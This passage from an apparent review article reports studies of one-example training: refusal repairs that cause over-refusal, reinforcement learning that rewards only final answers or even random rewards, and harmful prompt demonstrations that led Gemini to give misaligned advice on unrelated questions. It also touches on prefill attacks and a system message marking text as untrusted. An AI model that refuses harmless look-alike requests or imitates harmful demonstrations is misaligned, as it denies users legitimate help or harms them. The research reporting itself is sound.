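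Small interventions can also weaken refusals. Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that training on one prompt reduced refusals across categories of harm absent from the training.

The single refusal seemed to teach the models something about wording, which is a mild side behaviour. In one of Zhang and colleagues' sample answers, the original Llama 3 refuses a request about explosives and explains the danger and the legal consequences. The repaired model refuses in two short sentences and ends with "Please follow safety guidelines", which is almost identical to the last sentence of the training example.

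The same repair has yet to be tested on a model that had never learned to refuse. In the closest comparison, *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained base models on 1,000 refusals mixed with 20,000 ordinary instructions. The two larger models then gave safe responses to more than 90 per cent of harmful prompts. Lu and colleagues weren't looking for the smallest number of refusals that works, so their result doesn't show that one would have failed.

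### Harmless requests that look harmful

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on HEx-PHI, but the task scores show that the repaired models still wrote database queries and solved maths problems. On MT-bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, the Llama 2 model trained on database queries scored 7.15 out of 10 before the repair and 7.16 after it.

But few of these tasks resemble harmful requests. The harmless requests most likely to be wrongly refused share words or subjects with harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Refusing them is called over-refusal, and it is the form overgeneralization takes when the target behaviour is refusing harm. Zhang and colleagues report no test on such requests, so they did not measure how far the refusal overgeneralized.

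There are some reasons to suspect that it did. All three repaired models complied with fewer harmful requests than the originals, which suggests that the repair did more than return them to their earlier state. Zhang and colleagues also saw over-refusal directly when they varied the strength of the low-rank correction. Harmful compliance dropped to nearly zero above a strength of 0.8. Above 1.2, the model began to reject harmless requests and its task score fell quickly. The useful range they report is narrow, roughly 1.0 to 1.2.

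Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, show that training on refusals can overgeneralize badly. They fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3, a version that no longer refused most harmful requests, on many refusals. They then tested it on harmless rewrites of the harmful training requests that kept as much of the original content as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents legally. The model refused 3.6 per cent of the rewritten requests before training and all of them afterwards. It also refused 96 per cent of paraphrases that dropped some of the details.

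Adding harmless examples to the training data helped only when they were the rewritten requests rather than ordinary instructions. With about 22,000 ordinary instructions, the model complied with none of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI but refused 95.75 per cent of school maths problems. With 248 of the rewritten requests instead, it refused only 0.99 per cent of the maths problems and complied with 2.12 per cent of the HEx-PHI requests. Like the second prompt in a contrast pair, the rewritten requests keep the subject the same, so the subject no longer predicts whether to refuse. The model still refused 59 per cent of the difficult harmless requests in OR-Bench, a test for over-refusal.

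Zhang and colleagues' repair did less damage than this, since accuracy on maths problems barely changed. Ten updates are probably too few to cause a collapse that large. But their single refusal, like the refusals-only training, contains no information about which requests the model should still answer.

Lu and colleagues explain over-refusal by the same kind of gradient overlap that lets a refusal spread to new harmful requests. During training, their models' refusals of harmful prompts rose together with refusals of harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how to "eliminate jobs at my company". By the end, the models refused more than 20 per cent of the look-alikes. Lu and colleagues also found that K, the similarity term in Ren's formula, stayed high between the two kinds of prompt throughout training.

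They reduced the problem by adding a stage before the refusal training, in which they pushed the activations for harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes apart. The added stage used 500 harmful prompts and 250 look-alikes. Llama 3 then answered 85 per cent of the harmless requests in OR-Bench instead of 59 per cent, while its safety score fell from 93 to 91 per cent. Adding look-alikes with helpful answers to the training data instead left the OR-Bench figure at 59 per cent. Xue and colleagues had more success with added examples, perhaps because they derived each one from a refusal in the training set.

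A model can have this problem and still give few harmful answers. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a model that refused 99.5 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, another test for over-refusal, but answered only 32 per cent of the safe ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) concedes that a model which refused indiscriminately would pass every safety test it reports. Its experiments with training on refusals were inconclusive for that reason, and because the refusals had far fewer distinct wordings than the helpful answers in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues' repair has even less variety because it uses only one wording.

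Chhabra and colleagues tested their repair on 1,000 ordinary, harmless instructions. It raised the refusal rate by an average of 0.2 percentage points, whereas a standard method of steering with a refusal vector raised it by 94.0. Unlike a fixed vector, their weight change adds more of the refusal direction when the activations resemble those produced by harmful prompts. However, a harmless request that sounds harmful, such as how to kill a Python process, could also produce similar activations and be refused. A test on ordinary instructions, such as requests for recipes, would not detect those refusals.

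## Reinforcement learning on one mathematics problem

A model fine-tuned on one refusal sees the same reply in every pass. In reinforcement learning on one problem, the model trains on its own attempts instead, so the training text varies, but a program grades every attempt against the same stored answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes it as checking where the model ends up rather than showing it the path.

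### How one problem becomes many texts

Wang and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO. The model writes a group of eight solutions, and a program compares each final answer with the stored one. A match earns a reward r of 1, and anything else earns 0. The advantage of a solution is its reward compared with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If seven are correct, each correct solution has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. A group that is all correct or all wrong contributes nothing, because every solution in it has an advantage of zero.

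The reward can only reinforce solutions that the model already writes at least occasionally. Because the program doesn't check the working, the reward also reinforces any habit that tends to accompany correct answers.

Wang and colleagues added an entropy term, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more possible next tokens, making its solutions more varied. Another term keeps its replies close to the original model's.

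### The wind problem and the circle problem

Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. They tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on five other mathematics benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Wind problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
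| Circle problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Wang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported results for the version with the best average score on these same benchmarks. This probably raises the scores of all the trained versions slightly, but it doesn't give training on one problem an advantage over training on 1,209.

In the wind problem, the pressure P on a sail varies with the sail's area A and the cube of the wind's speed V, so P = kAV³. A wind of 8 miles per hour exerts 4 pounds on 2 square feet, which gives k = 1/256. The task is to find the wind speed that produces 32 pounds on 4 square feet. At that speed V³ = 2048, so V is about 12.7, but the stored answer is 12.8.

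The untrained model usually got every step right up to the cube root. In 128 attempts, it answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8 per cent of cases. It gave the rewarded answer, 12.8, which is slightly wrong, in only 6.3 per cent. At that rate, about 40 per cent of groups of eight attempts would include a rewarded solution, enough for learning to start.

The circle problem is to find the equation of a circle through three points and then the slope parameter of a line that cuts it. The untrained model solved it in 21.9 per cent of attempts. The model can't have learned much new mathematics from either problem.

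### Transfer to other subjects

The improvement extended well beyond the subject of the training problem. After training on the circle problem, which is geometry, the model's score on number theory rose from 24.2 to 83.9 per cent and its score on algebra from 37.1 to 89.5. Its geometry score rose less, from 39.0 to 63.4. Training on one number theory problem raised the number theory score to 66.1, while training on a precalculus problem raised it to 82.3. A developer evidently can't use the subject of the example to predict where the gains will appear.

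Gains outside mathematics were smaller. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was 48.0 per cent before training. It rose to 55.8 after training on the circle problem and to 52.0 after training on the wind problem, but fell to 42.2 after training on 1,209 problems.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* reports much larger gains in other subjects, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B. Its best training problem is a synthetic one about how many photons it takes to break the hydrogen bonds in a piece of DNA. Training on this problem raised the average score across eight subject groups from 6.4 to 30.8 per cent, and the biology score from 5.1 to 54.2 per cent. Training on a selected set of 1,389 mathematics problems gave an average of 25.0 per cent.

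The starting score of 5.1 per cent is suspiciously low, because many of the questions are multiple choice and random guessing should do better. Putting one prealgebra problem in the prompt, without any training, raised the biology score to 40.3 per cent. Most of the apparent transfer from mathematics to biology may therefore be the model learning to give a usable answer.

### Training past the point of mastery

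By step 100, the model was solving its training problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising. The benchmark average rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem, and by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind problem.

The formula for the advantage implies that a model can learn nothing more from a problem it always solves. Wang and colleagues attribute the continued learning to the entropy term, which keeps the model trying new approaches. Occasionally one fails, and a rare failure has a large negative advantage. They hypothesise that the training problem constrains this exploration, since the model can vary its reasoning as long as it still reaches the stored answer. In support of this, test scores improved little after step 150 without the entropy term.

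Exploration eventually degraded the model's writing, but only on the training problem. By step 1,860, its solutions to the wind problem mixed the correct calculation with fragments of code and unrelated words in several languages. Its answers to test problems remained readable, and it scored 74.0 per cent on MATH500. Ordinary memorization would have made its output worse on the test problems than on the training example.

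Since the program checks only the final answer, the gibberish did not reduce the model's reward. It is less clear why the gibberish appeared on only one problem, when the same updates had improved the model's answers to hundreds of others. A developer who read only the training outputs would have thought the model was ruined.

The model also showed a milder side effect late in training, using words such as "recheck" and "recalculate" more often on test problems. It had sometimes used them before training, and their use became slightly less common when the model trained on 1,209 problems.

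### How much of the gain was format

The training prompt tells the model to put its final answer in a box, a piece of mathematical markup that the grading program looks for. The untrained model often failed to do this. The table tracks the model trained on the wind problem and gives percentages for MATH500.

| Training step | Answers with a box | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 36.0 |
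| 20 | 83.6 | 53.8 |
| 60 | 97.4 | 69.8 |
| 500 | 96.6 | 70.4 |
| 1,300 | 96.6 | 72.2 |
| 1,860 | 94.2 | 74.0 |

Nearly 34 points of the 38-point improvement came in the first 60 steps, while the model was learning to use the box. The rest came after its use of the box had stopped increasing.

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the program could read, right or wrong. Training on the wind problem with this format reward raised the MATH500 score to 65.4 per cent and the six-benchmark average to 29.2. Rewarding only correct answers raised the scores to 72.8 and 35.0. The format reward thus produced 80 per cent of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the gain on the average. It had much the same effect with 1,209 problems, so format also accounts for a large part of the gain from ordinary training.

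"Format" covers more than boxing the answer. When Wang and colleagues had another language model look for correct answers, boxed or not, the untrained model scored 35.8 per cent, almost the same as under the program, so the missing answers weren't simply unboxed. As many as 40 per cent of the untrained model's responses ended in repetition, which may have prevented it from reaching an answer. Learning to finish its responses is useful, but doesn't mean the model has learned to reason.

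The remaining 7.4 points on MATH500 seem to depend on the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on only the last step of the wind problem, "Calculate the cube root of 2048", it scored 65.4 per cent, no better than with the format reward. The full problem first requires the model to set up an equation and find a constant, which they suggest leaves more room to explore different ways of reasoning.

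Prompting also recovered part of the gain. On the 7B version of the model, placing the wind problem and a model-written solution in the prompt raised the six-benchmark average from 22.4 to 37.4 per cent, while training on the problem raised it to 40.2. The prompt was much less effective on the 1.5B model, where the average was 25.5 per cent with the prompt and 35.0 with training.

The measured gain also depends on how carefully researchers test the original model. In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardized results and found many of them far too low. They argue that better prompts, recommended sampling settings and more careful reading of the answers could produce the same gains without training. In several cases, the trained model scored lower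 than the original model did when properly tested. They concede that some of their comparisons are not entirely fair, because the official scores used worked examples in the prompt and the trained models may not have had any.

A stricter evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B an average of 25.0 on the same six benchmarks, rather than 17.6. Against that baseline, the gain from the wind problem shrinks from 17.4 points to 10. For the 7B model, it shrinks from 17.8 points to 8.

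### Training with a wrong reward or none

Wang and colleagues also removed the reward and trained on the wind problem with only the entropy term. After 20 steps, the MATH500 score rose from 36.0 to 63.4 per cent. Tianle Wang, in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, repeated the experiment with the original code and got a rise from 39.8 to 63.8 per cent.

This procedure gives the model no information about which answers are correct. Wang and colleagues suspect that it mostly corrects the format of the model's answers, since the result is close to that of the format reward. Flatter probabilities might, for instance, help the model stop repeating itself. The effect is short-lived, because continued training makes the output random and accuracy falls to zero.

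They then restored the reward and changed the stored answer to the wind problem.

| Stored answer | MATH500 after training |
|---|---|
| 12.8 (slightly wrong) | 74.8 |
| 12.7 (correct) | 73.4 |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes guesses it) | 57.0 |
| A seven-digit number the model never guesses | 64.4 |

The seven-digit answer never earns a reward, so the improvement comes from the entropy term, and the result is about the same as with that term alone. Training on the answer 4 gives a worse result because the model can learn to produce that answer, and presumably learns some bad reasoning in the process. The model trained to answer 12.8 scored almost 18 points higher than the one trained to answer 4, which is good evidence that the reward teaches something besides format. But even the model trained to answer 4 scored 21 points higher than the untrained one.

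A nearly correct answer seems to be good enough for training. The DNA problem in *One Sample to Rule Them All* has a stored answer of two photons, but two photons supply only about 598.5 of the 600 kilojoules per mole required for the bonds, so the strict answer is three. Training on this problem still gave the best overall result in the comparison.

*Spurious Rewards* reports that even random rewards improve Qwen's mathematics models. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* lists the gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Correct rewards added 24.6 points, one-example training 21.4, rewards for incorrect answers 21.2, format rewards 19.8 and random rewards 15.8. Other popular open models, including Llama 3.2 3B and OLMo 2 7B, did not benefit in this way. A large gain from one-example training on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that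 the example itself taught the model anything.

### Critiques of one problem

Critique fine-tuning, like reinforcement learning, can turn one problem into many texts. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025) had ten open models write ten solutions each to the wind problem. Seven commercial models then criticized every solution, producing 700 critiques, of which 600 remained after filtering. The researchers fine-tuned models to write the critique when given the problem and a solution. The critiques average 614 tokens each, which makes nearly 370,000 tokens of training text.

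This method raised the six-benchmark average of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 27.3 to 42.2 per cent, slightly above the 40.2 reached with reinforcement learning. It used about 5 hours of GPU time, compared with more than 120 for reinforcement learning. Against the stricter baseline of 32.2, the gain is 10 points.

For comparison, Wang, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on 600 correct solutions to the wind problem, written by the same seven commercial models, and the average fell to 22.9. Many texts about one problem are evidently not enough. Correct solutions mostly repeat the same steps, while critiques discuss different mistakes, and this variety seems to help. When one model instead of ten wrote all the criticized solutions, the average reached only 37.6 to 38.7.

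Fine-tuning on solutions also did poorly with a full dataset of about 40,900 problems, averaging only 28.9, so the low score with one problem may be due more to this kind of fine-tuning than to the lack of variety. Format could also explain part of the advantage of critiques, because the commercial models had instructions to box the correct answer whenever a solution was wrong.

Some critiques were wrong. The sample critique printed in the paper approves a solution that gives the wind speed as 12, but its check of the answer miscalculates 1728 × 4 / 256 as 32 instead of 27. Filtering should have removed this critique, and it is unclear how many others like it remained.

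Training on one problem also helped with others on logic tasks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially scored 5.0 per cent on a task about ambiguous pronouns and other references. Training on critiques of one problem from that task raised the score to 24.2 per cent, but training on critiques of a problem about calculating times raised it to 28.3 per cent. Since the unrelated problem helped more, the model probably learned something quite general, such as how to work through a question and commit to an answer.

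Wang, Nie and colleagues report mixed results on models that already reason well, and conclude that the method works best for bringing out latent abilities.

### Where one problem is not enough

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-trained version of the same small model, averaged 35.6 on the six benchmarks before any extra training, almost exactly what the base model reached after training on the circle problem. When Wang and colleagues trained it on the wind problem, it gained only 1.5 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also gained 1.5 points from one problem, rising from 17.5 to 19.0, but training on 1,209 problems raised it only to 19.8.

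*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski et al., 2025) shows that training only a steering vector in each layer on full datasets recovered most of the gains from training all the weights, which supports the same interpretation.

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of this explanation. They compared training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one mathematics problem or one logic puzzle with training them on a full dataset. They judged how well a model suited a task by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The table gives some of the scores.

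| Model and test | Before | One example | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, Operation questions | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic puzzles | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama, Operation questions | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic puzzles | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

One example helped on the tasks that suited the model and did nothing on the others. The SynLogic rows are the most informative because both models could learn these puzzles from a full dataset. The failure with one example was therefore not due to a general inability to learn them.

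Qwen may also have succeeded in mathematics because it had seen the test problems before. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 problem, it completed the wording exactly in 21.2 per cent of cases, and in 40.2 per cent when they gave it the first 80 per cent. But it never completed an Operation question, and its score on those rose even more. Although prior exposure may have helped in mathematics, one-example training can work without it.

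The SynLogic result may have a simpler cause, though. The model never solved the puzzle that Wu and colleagues first selected, so training on it could provide no reward. This also makes it hard to attribute the 42-point gain on Operation questions to the puzzle. In a separate experiment with the full dataset, rewarding only incorrect answers raised Qwen's Operation score to 60.8, so much of that gain probably didn't require rewarding correct answers.

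Wu and colleagues tried two puzzles. Before training, Qwen solved the first in five of 16 attempts and the second in one, while Llama solved the first in three and the second in one. Both models quickly learned to solve the puzzles they trained on and got better at new puzzles of the same type, but they did not improve on other types.

The puzzle and the mathematics problem gave the models the same kind of feedback, but the effects spread much further in mathematics. A developer can get some idea of how far the effects will spread by sampling the model many times before training, on both the training problem and the other tasks that training should improve. If the model never solves the training problem, there is nothing to reward. If it solves that problem but almost never succeeds on the other tasks, training on one example is unlikely to help with them.

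## A few demonstrations in the prompt

Unlike training on one problem, which changes a model's weights over hundreds of steps, a demonstration in the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect depends on how the model uses the demonstration when it replies. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three solved problems: 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3. The next problem is 68 − 60, which a model would answer with 4 if it continued the sequence of answers and 8 if it did the arithmetic.

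### Copying, inferring and recognizing

A model that writes 4 is copying, because it extends a surface pattern in the demonstrations and ignores the new question. A model that writes 8 may have inferred the task by working out how each answer depends on its question, or it may have recognized the task as ordinary arithmetic, which it had already learned. Inference and recognition give the same result on a familiar task, but only inference can work on a task that is new to the model.

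Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, treat prompting as recognition. Their model starts with a probability for each task it knows and updates it on the prompt. For two tasks A and B, an instruction i and N demonstrations (xₙ, yₙ), and leaving aside the new input,

p(A | prompt) / p(B | prompt) = [p(A) / p(B)] × [p(i | A) / p(i | B)] × Πₙ [p(xₙ, yₙ | A) / p(xₙ, yₙ | B)]

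Bayes' rule applies again, with one factor for the instruction and one for each demonstration. If the demonstrations favour the right task on average, the probability of the wrong ones shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations. But a task missing from the model's earlier training has a prior of zero, so no number of demonstrations can raise its probability. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) argues that a model may still manage such a task if someone breaks it into familiar steps.

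An experiment on small models suggests that this limit is real. In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of GPT-2 from scratch to predict points on a curve from earlier points in the prompt. One copy was trained on five families of simple sine and cosine curves, and the other on four of those families plus curves that combined two of them. The test curve combined all four of the shared families, a combination that was in neither training set. With 30 or more points in the prompt, the first copy had a squared error of 0.184, about half that of random guessing, and the second had an error of 0.0007. The first copy barely improved however many points it got, while training on combinations of two families had enabled the second to learn a combination of four from the prompt.

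Large language models can infer some unfamiliar rules, but not easily. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests them on mathematics with altered rules. Most models given the rule in words and no examples did better than a model given 512 examples and no rule. The models weren't dismissing the examples as noise, because they behaved differently when every example followed a different rule. When they explained their answers, the rules they proposed usually reproduced the examples but were seldom the intended ones. The wine exchange has the same problem, which persisted here through hundreds of examples.

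### Demonstrations that fit two rules

Si and colleagues' test can measure these differences. Its demonstrations fit two rules, but the rules disagree on the test inputs. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations in random order, eight labelled 0 and eight labelled 1. The researchers averaged the results over three prompts and 1,200 test inputs. They used two versions of GPT-3: davinci, which had no instruction training, and text-davinci-002, which had some.

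Both models had a strong bias towards sentiment over shallow features of a review. When the labels fitted both the sentiment and the final punctuation mark, davinci's predictions matched the sentiment on 98.3 per cent of test inputs and text-davinci-002's on 99.1 per cent. The demonstrations supported both rules equally, so this bias must have come from the models.

The preference varied with the task and the model. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, davinci gave the answer that fitted the meaning only 31.9 per cent of the time. Its other answers fitted features such as genre or the words the sentences shared. Text-davinci-002 gave the answer that fitted the meaning 66.1 per cent of the time. Neither model had a clear preference when the intended task was to spot toxic comments.

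Si and colleagues then tried to make the models follow the less favoured rule. They replaced 0 and 1 with meaningful labels such as "long" and "short", stated the rule in an instruction, or explained each demonstration ("The review ends with an exclamation mark"). They also tried replacing half of the demonstrations with reviews on which the intended rule and sentiment disagreed. The table shows the percentage of cases in which text-davinci-002 followed the intended rule instead of sentiment.

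| Intended rule | No change | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations | Eight deciding demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 | 99.3 |
| Length | 1.4 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 | 23.9 |
| Words in capitals | 1.6 | 12.8 | 38.3 | 44.0 | 43.8 |
| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 49.5 | 2.0 |

Almost all the methods tried could switch the model from sentiment to topic, but none made it follow punctuation more than half the time, which is no better than chance.

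The 2.0 per cent in the last row is surprisingly low. If a model assigns each label a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, each deciding demonstration favours the punctuation rule by nine to one, and eight of them together favour it by about 43 million to one. The model still followed sentiment almost every time. Either it gave the punctuation rule practically no prior probability, or it didn't represent punctuation in a form it could use here. Si and colleagues suspect something like the second explanation for word overlap between two sentences, another feature that was hard to get the model to use.

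The wording of the prompt sometimes had a larger effect than the evidence in it. In the sentence-pair task, text-davinci-002 initially followed genre on 34.1 per cent of inputs. Eight deciding demonstrations raised this to 75.7 per cent, whereas meaningful labels raised it to 96.6 per cent.

### The same kind of test on newer models

Those GPT-3 models are now several generations old. Wen and colleagues ran similar tests on OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. They compared the probabilities each copy gave to the competing answers, so a model couldn't fail merely by formatting its answer badly.

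The results varied sharply between checkpoints. On problems like the run of 1, 2 and 3, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, zero after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks remained steady throughout. The 7-billion-parameter model copied more, and its score on one letter-counting task stayed near zero throughout pre-training.

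Another test reversed the usual labels, so that "a great movie" counted as negative. A model that only recognizes the task as sentiment classification will keep calling good reviews positive. On film reviews, the small models consistently did that, while the large ones often followed the demonstrations. Here too, the models switched back and forth between the two behaviours during training.

Training noise doesn't seem to explain the swings, because one more training step hardly changed the probabilities. Wen and colleagues propose that shallow and general mechanisms compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which prevails.

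These models were unfinished, but some of the differences between them remained after later training. Wen and colleagues gave the same general post-training to two copies, one that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly. The first then scored 53 per cent for robustness against attacks that write the start of the model's reply, and the second scored 21 per cent. A developer therefore can't assume that a demonstration that worked on one model will have the same effect on its successor, even if their benchmark scores are similar.

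### Harmful demonstrations and unrelated questions

A model can also recognize a character from its prompt. Wen and colleagues gave models 90 to 102 questions and answers containing generic facts about a historical figure, such as his dog's name, Blondi. When asked its own name, the larger OLMo model answered "Hitler" about 90 per cent of the time from 2 trillion training tokens onward. A model might similarly infer from demonstrations of bad advice that the assistant is a reckless or malicious character.

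*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2025) showed that narrow harmful examples in the prompt can lead a model to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, without any change to its weights. The paper explains the misalignment as a conflict between safety and following the context, and reports that instructions to prioritize the context strengthened the effect.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that such prompts both expose the model to harmful text and end with an empty slot for it to fill in the same way. To separate the two, the researchers kept the harmful answers fixed and changed only their presentation.

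Each prompt contained eight pieces of bad advice about either investments or extreme sports. The advice appeared either as demonstrations, each with the user's original question, or word for word as documents to consult. The experiment used ten separate sets of eight for each topic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 64 questions each time. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the replies for alignment and coherence, and incoherent replies did not count as misaligned.

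With demonstrations, 30.6 per cent of replies were misaligned for finance and 32.3 per cent for sports, compared with 0.6 and 0.8 per cent with documents. Demonstrations produced more misaligned replies for all ten sets in both subjects, by 11 to 44 percentage points. One question was about feeling isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home when given the demonstrations, but suggested learning a few basic phrases when given the documents.

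Some of the 64 questions touched on money or danger, so the model might have been staying on topic. Liu and colleagues removed every question near finance, physical risk, medicine, crime or acute vulnerability. On the remaining 35, 28.6 and 31.4 per cent of replies were still misaligned with demonstrations, compared with 1.1 and 1.4 per cent with documents. Human raters who didn't know which condition a reply came from found much the same difference in a sample of 320 replies.

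### Advice to follow or evidence to consult

Demonstrations and documents differ in several ways, including the question-and-answer layout. Liu and colleagues varied these differences one at a time, using a single set of financial advice.

| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5 |
| Documents to consult | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0 |
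| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9 |
| The same log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3 |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0 |

Questions and answers had almost no effect when a label marked them as something other than behaviour to continue, so the layout evidently isn't the cause. An instruction to imitate the text made even documents dangerous.

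The instruction alone didn't produce misaligned replies either. Liu and colleagues wrote safe advice within two words of the length of each harmful answer, and told the model to continue in that style. None of the replies was misaligned, compared with 54.3 per cent with the harmful advice and the same instruction.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary obedience would also produce this result, because an obedient model will behave badly when told to imitate bad behaviour. The demonstrations are more interesting because they contained no such instruction. Gemini followed their pattern as if it had been told to, and did so when answering questions about philosophy and creative writing.

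A message with higher authority could cancel the effect. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini to imitate the harmful text in the user's message, between 40.0 and 56.2 per cent of its replies were misaligned. They then added a system message, which the developer controls, marking that text as untrusted evidence. In every condition, none of the 105 replies was then misaligned. They did not test attacks designed to get around the system message.

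### Which models are susceptible

Gemini was the most susceptible model tested. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies 10.9 per cent of the time after the financial demonstrations and 12.5 per cent after demonstrations that stated common false beliefs. For Kimi K2.5, the rate reached 6.2 per cent with the false beliefs, but the financial demonstrations had almost no effect. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned replies.

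The zeros come from a quick screen with 32 replies per condition, which could have missed a small effect. A model that gave misaligned replies 5 per cent of the time would give none in 32 independent replies about one time in five. The screen is still good evidence that these models don't react like Gemini.

Models also differed in which text they imitated. Liu and colleagues placed the harmful answers either in the assistant's own earlier messages or in the output of a tool, such as a database the model had consulted, and then asked the model to continue in the same style. Gemini imitated the answers about equally in both cases. But with financial advice, Grok gave misaligned replies 35.2 per cent of the time when the text came from the assistant and 1.0 per cent when it came from the tool.

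Open models from the Qwen and Mistral families did not respond consistently to demonstrations, even when given 128, and most refused or became incoherent. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave no misaligned replies after eight demonstrations of bad financial advice, although Dunefsky had induced misalignment in a coding model from the same family with steering vectors optimized on single examples. The two experiments used different harmful material, so the comparison is loose. Still, a model can decline to imitate a demonstration, whereas a steering vector changes the model's activations regardless of how the model interprets the example.

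Liu and colleagues also looked for a direction in the activations of gpt-oss-20B that marked harmful text as behaviour to continue. They found one that distinguished this condition from the others on new data. When they steered the model with it, subtracting the direction reduced misalignment only slightly and unevenly, and adding it did not increase misalignment. The direction may therefore accompany the behaviour without causing it.

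### Which demonstrations, and in what order

The choice of demonstrations matters because many don't distinguish between the competing rules. Tong and colleagues give the example of Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris, followed by USA. Tokyo and Paris are both the capitals and the largest cities of their countries, so the answer could be Washington or New York.

Suppose a model favours the capital over the largest city by four to one before it reads the demonstrations. Tokyo and Paris fit both rules, so they leave the odds unchanged, as would Britain → London. Australia → Sydney fits only the largest-city rule. If the model expects one answer in a hundred to be wrong, adding this demonstration multiplies the odds for that rule by 99, which makes them about 25 to one in favour of New York. One demonstration for which the rules give different answers can therefore change the odds more than any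 number for which they give the same answer, provided that the model considers both rules.

Demonstrations can also suggest a rule that the developer never thought of. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (Marquardt and Brule, 2025) describes a hypothetical prompt for classifying product reviews, in which the positive example is about a toothbrush and the negative one is about a phone. The model might then judge toothbrushes more favourably than phones, an effect the paper calls example-choice bias.

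The prompts in their experiment contained instructions but no demonstrations, so it didn't measure that bias. The target behaviour was a conversational tone for voice assistants, judged by a readability score. Even when the instruction stated the target score, GPT-4o mini reached it in only 29.4 per cent of replies and GPT-4.1 mini in 45.6 per cent. Fine-tuning on 100 examples raised both to about 90 per cent. Restack, which sponsored the study, sells a system for deploying fine-tuned models. A readability score is also a rough measure of tone, since simple text can still sound stiff.

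They based their training questions on randomly chosen Wikipedia passages and rejected any question too similar to an earlier one. The questions covered so many subjects that a conversational style could not become associated with any particular topic. A single demonstration always pairs the style with one topic, but a developer can vary the products across a handful of review demonstrations to get the same effect on a small scale.

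The labels and order of even well-chosen demonstrations can have unwanted effects. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) notes that models tend to predict the label that appears most often or last in the demonstrations, and that they sometimes copy words from the demonstrations instead of doing the task. Eight demonstrations can appear in 40,320 orders, and earlier studies found that order alone can substantially change a model's accuracy. Si and colleagues reduced these effects by balancing the labels, shuffling the demonstrations and correcting for the model's bias towards certain labels. A developer who uses one fixed prompt without these precautions could see a preference that differs from the averages Si and colleagues report.

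In Tong and colleagues' analysis, repeating one misleading instruction before every demonstration does no more harm than giving it once, so enough good demonstrations can outweigh it. But if each demonstration has a different misleading instruction, the harm can grow with the number of demonstrations, and adding more may not help.

### What happens at one demonstration

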